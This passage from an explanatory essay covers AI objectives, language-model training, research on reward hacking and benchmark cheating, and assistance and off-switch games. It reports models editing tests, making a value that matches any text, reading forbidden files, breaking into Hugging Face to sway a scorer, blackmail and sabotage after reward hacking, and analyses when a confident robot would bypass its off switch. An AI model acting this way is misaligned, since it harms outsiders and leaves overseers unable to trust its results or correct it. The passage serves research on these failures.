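They illustrate the idea with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. If a program instead filled the world with random blocks, the world would almost certainly contain neither a city nor any of the buildings the player would hate most, such as ones shaped like giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore much worse than the baseline but better than what a malicious agent would produce. This fits the usual concern about misspecified objectives, that an agent will destroy what people value as a side effect and not out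 of spite.

Performance *V* is *η*-catastrophic if

*V* ≤ *η* × (orthogonal value) + (1 − *η*) × (baseline value),

where *η* is between 0 and 1. In one example, the state of the world is a position on a grid of 48 by 48 squares, with a good spot and a bad spot in unknown places. People have already moved the state towards the good spot and will keep doing so. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the progress people have already made and 3.7 from the progress they will make without the agent. The orthogonal value is 0, because a random square is as likely to be near the bad spot as the good one. An agent that scores 7 has destroyed about a tenth of the value at stake, and one that scores 2 has destroyed about three-quarters.

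The definition doesn't show that a misspecified agent will end up near the orthogonal value. It also affects how to read the earlier theorems. In an early version of that work, Marklund and colleagues defined catastrophe by what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now call that approach problematic because it relies on the assumption that such an agent would do terrible things. The formula for the number of bits can still be correct, but anyone who calls a result below the threshold a catastrophe has to justify that description separately.

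The new definition also has a weakness, since it applies to the agent's expected score before deployment. Suppose an agent on the grid has a 99 per cent chance of scoring 8.5 and a 1 per cent chance of scoring 0. Its expected score is about 8.4, which is above the baseline, so the definition doesn't count its performance as catastrophic to any degree, even though many people would refuse to deploy the agent.

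## What objectives language models are trained on

Developers of large language models first train a neural network to imitate human writing by predicting it. They then adjust the same network to produce answers that earn high scores. These scores may come from a model of human judgements, an automatic check or an assessment against written principles. Behaviour learned in one stage can persist after the next.

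### Predicting human text

The first stage, pretraining, is imitation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. For a text made up of tokens *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, training tries to raise

log π(*w*₁) + log π(*w*₂ | *w*₁) + … + log π(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

Next-token prediction is the cleaning robot's imitation objective, with the preceding text as the history and the next token as the action. Nobody has to define good writing, and the internet has a vast number of examples.

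The objective rewards a model for accurately predicting what people write, even when what they write is false. Suppose that 80 per cent of the texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 20 per cent with "Sydney". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets an average score of −0.50, which is the best possible. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 gets −0.93, although it gives the correct answer more often.

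The preceding text often reveals whether the writer is careful, and a good model adjusts its predictions accordingly. But the objective doesn't specify which kind of writer a user wants to hear from, or even that a question should get an answer. On an exam paper, for example, the text after a question is usually another question. Developers therefore continue the training on a smaller set of conversations that people wrote or approved. This narrows down whose behaviour the model copies, but the model is still learning to imitate.

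### Reward models fitted to comparisons

People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. Developers collect many such choices and train a reward model, a second neural network, to predict them. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If the reward model gives answers *A* and *B* the scores *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*), the probability that a person prefers *A* is

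P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))</sup>).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If three-quarters of people prefer *A*, its score should be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The size of a gap between two scores therefore depends on how consistently people choose one answer over the other, which can differ from how much the choice matters. Suppose 95 per cent of judges prefer a medical answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. The gap is ln 19, or about 2.9. If a dangerous error in a dose is harder to spot, and only 75 per cent of judges prefer the correct dose, the gap is 1.1. A reward model that added up these penalties would rate a well-spelled answer with the wrong dose above a misspelled answer with the right one. (MYCIN's certainty factors had a related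 flaw, since they mixed likelihood with importance.)

Developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. They commonly maximise

E[*r*(answer)] − *β* × *D*(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this stage and *D* measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from it. The first term rewards results, and the second keeps the model close to its imitation of people. The designer has to choose *β*, and if it is too small, the model can over-optimise the reward model, as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment.

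This stage doesn't settle whose judgements should count when people disagree, or what to do about faults that judges can't see. Judges may also like an answer for a bad reason. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found people can prefer answers that agree with the user, and that optimising for those preferences can make a model less truthful.

### Automatically checked rewards

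For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on unit tests, each of which specifies an input and the expected output. The model might receive 1 point if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Like AlphaGo's objective of winning, this objective depends only on the result.

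Unit tests check only part of what a program should do, so an incorrect program can pass them. If a program meant to recognise prime numbers is tested only on 7 and 8, it will pass by answering "yes" to 7 and "no" to everything else. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an even simpler trick, in which the code ends the whole process before any test has run, and the checker awards the point because it finds no failures.

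Training can turn tricks of this kind into habits. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the test cases. Anthropic attributed this partly to training that had rewarded such code, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026).

### Written principles

Some developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. It ranks instructions by source, so that a company using the model in a product can restrict what users do with it but can't override OpenAI's own rules. Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Unlike MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the constitution gives reasons for much of its guidance, and it leaves many decisions to the model's judgement.

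Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a written list of principles to train a language model. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices help to train a reward model. The principles therefore influence the final system through another model's interpretation of them.

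Written principles also leave many decisions to the model. A model that should be both honest and kind still has to decide what to tell someone who has written a bad poem. And when a principle is turned into a score, a model can learn to raise the score without following the principle. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back one training run after agents learned, among other things, to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

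### Whether understanding people is enough

A good objection to this concern about objectives is that language models understand what people mean. The robot that broke a vase had no concept of a vase or of what it meant to its owner, but a language model can explain what King Midas's wish left out. An employer doesn't give a new assistant a utility function, and someone who asks a language model to fix a program shouldn't need to add that deleting the tests is not a solution. If models can fill in such gaps as a sensible person would, nobody has to write an exact objective.

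Everyday use supports much of this, since people often give language models vague requests and get useful results. But a user's instruction is part of the model's input, and training determines how the model responds to it. Training that rewards passing tests could produce a model that correctly predicts which actions the user would object to and takes them anyway. Dharna and colleagues argue that training on internet-scale data has not solved the problem of gamed objectives and can make it worse. To test the objection, researchers have to put models in situations where the user's meaning is clear but a score rewards something else.

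### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the unit tests in two sets of programming tasks so that a model could pass only by disobeying its instructions. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, which contains short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which contains faults in real software with many files. In the "one-off" version of each task, they changed one expected output to a wrong answer, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. The instructions told the model to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

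OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. Models often edited the tests. In one case, GPT-5 instead created a value that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

Clear instructions made a large difference on the short problems. GPT-5 passed 92 per cent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under a looser instruction and 1 per cent under the strict one. For o3, the strict instruction reduced the rate from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. (The loosest instruction asked for code that passed all the tests, so passing was not clearly disobedient.) Giving models a command for requesting human help also substantially lowered the pass rates of OpenAI's models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, with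 GPT-5's falling from 54 to 9 per cent. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These results partly support the objection, because a few ordinary sentences often corrected the models' behavior without any change to the reward function. But Zhong and colleagues found those sentences by trying several versions, and GPT-5 still disobeyed the strict ones in over half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Some models may also have misunderstood. A programmer who finds that a test contradicts the description might reasonably suspect that the description is wrong, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its code as keeping compatibility with older software.

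Newer models did better in a small follow-up. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave seven of the conflicting tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of them edited the protected test in 46 runs without added pressure. Wording still affected whether Claude Fable 5.1 asked for human help. It did so in all 13 of these runs that used Zhang's explicit instruction, but in none of the seven that used the original benchmark's wording. When a message falsely claimed that someone had authorised the edit, GPT-5.6 Sol made it in two of seven runs with unrestricted tools. Zhang counted only edits to the test file, so the results don't show whether any model got round the test in another way.

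### Gaming before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for the same kind of behaviour outside programming. They built eight settings, five of which involved no code. In one, a customer-service agent had to send every customer a rating link, but could improve its ratings by leaving out the link when the customer was angry. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. All the frontier models they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least.

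They also compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve its reasoning. The gaming rate rose in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170 per cent would take a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in coding settings and by 43 per cent in the others.

This comparison matters to the objection because both models in a pair had learned from the same human text. The later model presumably understood people at least as well, yet it gamed more. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the training had rewarded similar tricks or taught a general style of reasoning that made gaming more likely.

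All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort had a higher average rate of gaming at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. This suggests that gaming doesn't come mostly from hasty misreadings, since more time to think should have reduced those. Telling models not to use the particular trick available reduced gaming in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low, but in real use people often won't know which trick to forbid.

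### Cheating when a task calls for honest work

*CheatBench*, by Phan and colleagues, tests AI agents in situations where an ordinary person would understand what counts as cheating without a list of rules. For example, an agent writes a story for an interviewer who will assess its writing ability, and a log file shows where another candidate's story is stored. Finding the log doesn't count as cheating, but reading the other story does. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories of task, and the agents' averages across the categories ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. These averages combine cheating rates from nine categories with a score from the tenth, which measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion.

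In one run, a manager was supposed to assess how well Claude Opus 5 could design proteins. After a checker rejected seven of its attempts, the agent searched for a colleague's designs. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent thought it shouldn't look at or copy them because this would misrepresent its abilities. It opened the colleague's file with its next command. This is only one run, but lack of understanding can't explain why the agent opened the file.

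The researchers also added a short reminder to the instructions for four agents. The table gives the average score across the ten categories, in per cent.

| Agent | No reminder | Told to submit its own work | Told "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 47.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 46.0 | 16.3 | 13.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 36.7 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 74.9 | 79.6 | 58.9 |

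"Don't cheat!" doesn't define cheating, so if it reduced GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4 to 2.8, the model could probably already tell in most cases which actions the user would object to. Someone who thinks understanding is enough can reply that the agent just needed to know that the rule mattered, since reading files you come across is often acceptable at work. This is a fair reply for GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 58.9.

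The wording of a task also affects how often agents cheat. In a separate chess test, agents had access to a chess engine they weren't supposed to consult. The task originally referred to beating the best chess programs, a goal no agent could reach by playing fairly. When Phan and colleagues changed that one sentence to refer to playing "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to 15 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30 per cent to zero.

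Some tasks in *CheatBench* have a similar problem, although the agents aren't told about it. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the true number of pieces, and the protein checker accepts only sequences planted in advance. The cheating rates therefore come partly from agents whose honest attempts keep failing, and are a poor guide to how often the same agents would cheat on work they could finish honestly.

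### How cheating affects measurements of ability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some software tasks by extracting information about hidden tests or finding source code that revealed the expected answer (METR, 2026). METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

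| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. A lenient score overstates how much useful work the model can do, while a strict one may fail to count skills the model could have used honestly.

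Gaming an evaluation can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Their apparent motive was to get the evaluation's scorer to accept their results, according to METR's investigation (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### What a model learns from gaming its training

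A model that learns to game one kind of task may also change in other ways. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. According to Jose and Stastny, models that learned to exploit the tests also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and sometimes faked good behaviour, although they had not been rewarded for any of this.

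MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the wider change by using training instructions that described gaming the tests as acceptable. The model still learned to game them, but it mostly didn't develop the other bad behaviour. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to exploit them. By the end of training, the models that had learned to game the tests did so almost every time. The researchers also measured misbehaviour in other situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to game scored clearly worse than models that hadn't. However, those that had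 learned to game under training instructions that presented it as acceptable scored close to models that never gamed.

Not every study has found that inoculation helps. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, but acknowledged that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made their result hard to interpret.

In Jose and Stastny's version, the two groups of models differed only in whether they were given the special instruction. Both were trained on the same reward and learned to game the tests, but they behaved differently in other situations. A reward function therefore doesn't fully determine what a model learns from it. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad character. If so, a model that learns to cheat also becomes more like the people and machines that cheat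 in human writing, unless its instructions give an innocent explanation for the cheating.

They also tested whether documents could replace the special instruction. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to game the tests, it behaved worse than a model trained without the documents. On a combined scale where higher is worse, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents.

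This is a warning for developers who rely on written principles, because a model can endorse a principle in conversation without the principle guiding what it learns later. The experiment didn't directly test the Model Spec or Claude's constitution. Jose and Stastny used one fairly old model, and they expect that real training on such documents is much larger and may work better. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with a particular style of moral reasoning, and this worked, perhaps because the model had no existing association to overcome.

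### Three failures with different remedies

When a language model does something its user didn't want, there are at least three possible explanations.

- **The objective was wrong.** The training reward gave full marks to code that ended before the tests ran, and the model learned to write such code.
- **The objective was right, but the model learned a different goal.** Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.
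- **The user gave a clear instruction, and the model didn't follow it.** GPT-5 did this when it passed impossible tests after being told to stop.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed a simple example of goal misgeneralisation in the video game CoinRun. They trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct, but getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same amount on every training level, so the reward couldn't favour the first goal over the second.

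The same thing could happen to a language model with flawless unit tests. "Write correct code" and "make the tests pass" earn the same reward as long as only correct code passes. If the model has learned the second goal, the difference may appear only when someone gives it a task with a faulty test. (Whether language models have stable goals at all is disputed.)

When a language model ignores an instruction, the cause may be a wrong objective or a misgeneralised goal, since training determines how the model responds to instructions. It may also be an ordinary mistake, such as losing track of a rule during a long task. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because they can't inspect the training tasks and rewards.

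The remedy depends on the explanation. A developer can repair a wrong objective by adding tests or penalising known tricks. Better scoring of the same tasks may not fix goal misgeneralisation, which calls for more varied training, such as levels with the coin in different places. If the model ignored an instruction, the developer can reward obedience even when obeying lowers the model's score on the task. A user who can't retrain the model can still limit what it can do. When Zhong and colleagues hid the unit tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also completed fewer of the original SWE-bench tasks. Letting the models read but not edit the tests restored their performance, though they could still write code that recognised the tests and gave the expected answers.

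## Machines that are uncertain about the objective

A developer who repairs a training reward still gives the system an objective that it treats as complete. Russell considers this the basic mistake of the standard model. He proposes building machines that try to achieve what people want but are uncertain what that is. This uncertainty gives them a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

Early AI programs often treated the state of the world and the effects of their actions as known. In the 1980s researchers dropped both assumptions and adopted probability, but most still treated the objective as known. Pathfinder, for example, calculated a probability for every disease but took its utilities from one pathologist's answers. Russell finds this oversight hard to explain, since researchers were already working on problems such as recommending medical treatments, where nobody knows all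 the relevant preferences at the start.

A machine that can never learn more about its objective can ignore its uncertainty, because it would act the same way if it replaced all the possible objectives with their probability-weighted average. Suppose a robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that Sam wants coffee and a 40 per cent chance that Sam wants tea. If it can't find out which, it should bring coffee. Asking would let it bring the right drink every time, but a robot that has only the averaged objective has no reason to ask.

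In *Human Compatible*, Russell sets out three principles for a new model:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine doesn't know for certain what people prefer.
3. What the machine learns about people's preferences comes, in the end, from how they behave.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A reinforcement learning system starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998, starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Many versions use Bayes' theorem. If *θ* is a possible set of preferences and *a* is an action the person took, then

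P(*θ* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *θ*) × P(*θ*).

The system therefore needs a model of how people with given preferences *θ* act. A common model makes the probability of an action *a*, P(*a* | *θ*), proportional to e^(*βQ*), where *Q* is the value of the action to someone with those preferences and *β* measures how reliably people choose the better option.

Suppose a gardener walks round a flower bed instead of across it. Going round is better by 2 points if the gardener cares about the flowers, and worse by 2 points if not. With *β* = 1, a gardener who cares goes round with probability 0.88, and one who doesn't care goes round with probability 0.12. A robot that began with even odds and saw the gardener go round would now assign a probability of 0.88 to the gardener caring about the flowers. A robot that only imitated the gardener would learn just to walk round the bed, but this robot would also have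 a reason to avoid other actions that damage the flowers, such as parking a wheelbarrow on them.

Classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if alone. This is reasonable for a robot that learns from old recordings, but people behave differently when they know a machine is trying to help.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this situation as a game, now called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on preferences *θ* that only the person knows. Together they try to maximise

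E[*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀ᴴ, *a*₀ᴿ; *θ*) + *γR*(*s*₁, *a*₁ᴴ, *a*₁ᴿ; *θ*) + …],

where *a*ᴴ is the person's action and *a*ᴿ is the robot's. The person knows that the robot is learning, so an action can be worth taking partly for what it teaches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who acts as they would alone may get a worse result.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show the difference with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, and then the robot places the last.

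Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts with a probability of only 0.2 for it. The person puts a block at the side. By classical inverse reinforcement learning, someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. The probability of the wide shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have put its own at the side. The robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does, and this is true whenever its starting probability for the wide shape is below a third.

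A robot that expects the person to teach it reasons instead that someone who wanted the tall shape would do better to start with the top, because only the tall shape has a block there. It therefore concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape, however unlikely that shape seemed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning gives the best possible result in a class of games where the person can signal any goal without wasting a move.

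But the robot can now make the opposite mistake. A person who wants the tall shape but starts at the side without thinking will get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism that such robots depend heavily on people intending to teach. They reply that people have more control over a robot that responds more strongly to their actions, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

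Larger assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made the exact calculation exponentially faster, but it remained too slow for most practical tasks.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied repeated games in which the person and the machine both learn. With only ten possible preferences, and ten actions each for the person and the machine, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies to consider. Their efficient algorithms guarantee that, over enough rounds, the average reward is at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share,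 unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective would change this. The robot in the paper can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

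Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which, but the robot doesn't.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 points more than acting at once, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot pursuing the person's utility never loses by deferring to someone who always judges correctly. The robot gains if it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is an example of the value of information, which Pathfinder used to choose its next test.

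The robot gains by waiting for the person's decision only if that decision is related to the value of the action. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, the robot would do no better by waiting to see whether it struck than by choosing the better of acting immediately and switching itself off.

People also make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

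0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

The value of deferring is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. A robot that expected the person to be wrong half the time would calculate a value of 1 for deferring, so it would act at once.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

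### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers will probably go on writing reward functions, so a robot needs some way to use them without taking them literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer chooses a written reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer has in mind. The robot then asks which true rewards would have made that choice sensible:

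P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on simulated maps. A designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass, and the training maps contain no lava. The test map is 5 per cent lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may walk across the lava, because the designer forgot to penalise it.

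With inverse reward design, the robot infers that the written reward would have produced the same behaviour in training whether lava was good, harmless or terrible. The reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, so the robot remains uncertain about it. In the experiments, the robot avoided lava even when it had no separate label for lava and had to work from raw observations.

Uncertainty alone wouldn't have made the robot avoid the lava. Suppose it gives equal probabilities to lava being worth +10, 0 and −10, and crossing saves 2 points of travel. Crossing is then worth 2 points on average, so a robot that maximised expected value would cross. The robot in the experiments also planned cautiously. If it judges each route by its worst plausible result, crossing scores −8 and going round scores 0. The same caution would make a household robot avoid a harmless new rug until someone told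 it that rugs were fine.

The method also assumes that the designer's written reward leads to approximately the best behaviour in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states. OpenAI's boat-racing reward failed on the course where the researchers trained the boat, so a robot that made this assumption about that reward would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

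Most early experiments with assistance games used tiny worlds and fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger game in Minecraft, with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the blueprint. The pair earns 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes and loses 1 for each mistake.

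A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program then searches through possible sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, does in chess.

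Training also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared eight models of these people. They chose a model that combined imitating the recordings with planning towards the goal. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned from simulated people building houses, and the other also learned from an expert human assistant.

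| Assistant | Simulated person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rating from real people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of builders | 240 | 2.3% | Not tested |
| Imitation of builders and an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human assistant | – | – | 4.0 |

The ratings come from 16 people, each of whom built the same house several times with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

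This is good evidence that a machine can solve a large assistance game well enough to help real people. But the form of the objective was known, because every goal was an arrangement of blocks and every correct block was worth the same. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, as many language models are, because single moves in Minecraft are hard to rate.

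### Asking or acting in language models

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models that can either act on an ambiguous request or ask a question first. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and give each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. The assistant asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

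In one test, REVOIR prepared meals in a text-based simulation for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. After learning from examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of its current users' preferences. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR even did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

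Another test used ambiguous factual questions, and in one version users could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR asked fewer questions in that version, because a quick answer followed by a correction often worked just as well as asking first. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think these models spend the extra effort on composing an answer instead of checking whether they have understood the question.

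A language model simulated the user throughout, and real users may give vaguer answers. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so, like Pathfinder, it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only if both are asked.

### Confident machines and fallible people

The off-switch result has an awkward consequence. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, and suppose it is above 0.5. Acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so the robot should defer only if

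*e* < 1 − *p*.

A robot has reason to defer to a person only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's own estimated chance of being wrong. When *p*, the robot's estimated chance of being right, is 0.6, the person can be wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, but when *p* is 0.99 the limit is 1 per cent. A robot that keeps learning about people may therefore become confident enough to stop deferring to them.

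One reply is that people should sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances.

The reply works only if the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose it calculates a probability of 0.99 when the correct figure is 0.6, and the person is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The robot acts at once, which has a true expected value of 2, although deferring would have had an expected value of 5.5. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers shouldn't build AI systems on learning methods that don't account for uncertainty. Even a well-calibrated robot might bypass the person if it had another source of information.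 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it could disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

The robot also needs a correct estimate of *e*. If it believes that a careful person is wrong half the time, it will ignore the off switch when it should obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls their assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of human error, but someone still has to specify that pattern.

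People's behaviour doesn't always reveal what they want. A person who often skips their medicine may not want it or may just be forgetful. A machine that assumes every choice is deliberate will conclude that they don't want it and stop reminding them. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues could check their models against people whose goals they knew, which isn't possible in most of life. The assistants trained with models of people as purely reward-seeking did worst.

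### Where the prior comes from

A bad prior can bring back the problems of a fixed objective, because Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability that starts at zero. If a self-driving car's prior covers only journey time and collisions, the car will never learn from passengers' complaints that they dislike feeling sick. Similarly, if the robot in the off-switch game assigns zero probability to its action being harmful, it expects to gain nothing by deferring to a human who judges perfectly and to lose by deferring to one who makes mistakes.

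Defenders can reply that a prior is much easier to write than an objective, since it only has to include the right answer among many others. Language models may help by suggesting possibilities that a designer would forget. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used one in this way because they had no reliable prior over everything a user might mean. But the assistant then considers only what the language model suggests. (*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper doubt, that people may not have a single utility function to discover.)

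*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that already tries to maximise a person's utility, and that building such a machine is an open problem. Laidlaw and colleagues could train their assistant towards the person's goal because they had the blueprint and could score every block. For language models, they suggest having a second model judge whether the assistant has completed a written task. They expect this to discourage deception, because fooling the user wouldn't fool a judge that knew the task. But the judge would be another proxy objective, and the assistant might learn to exploit its mistakes as it would a reward model's.

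### Preferences that conflict and change

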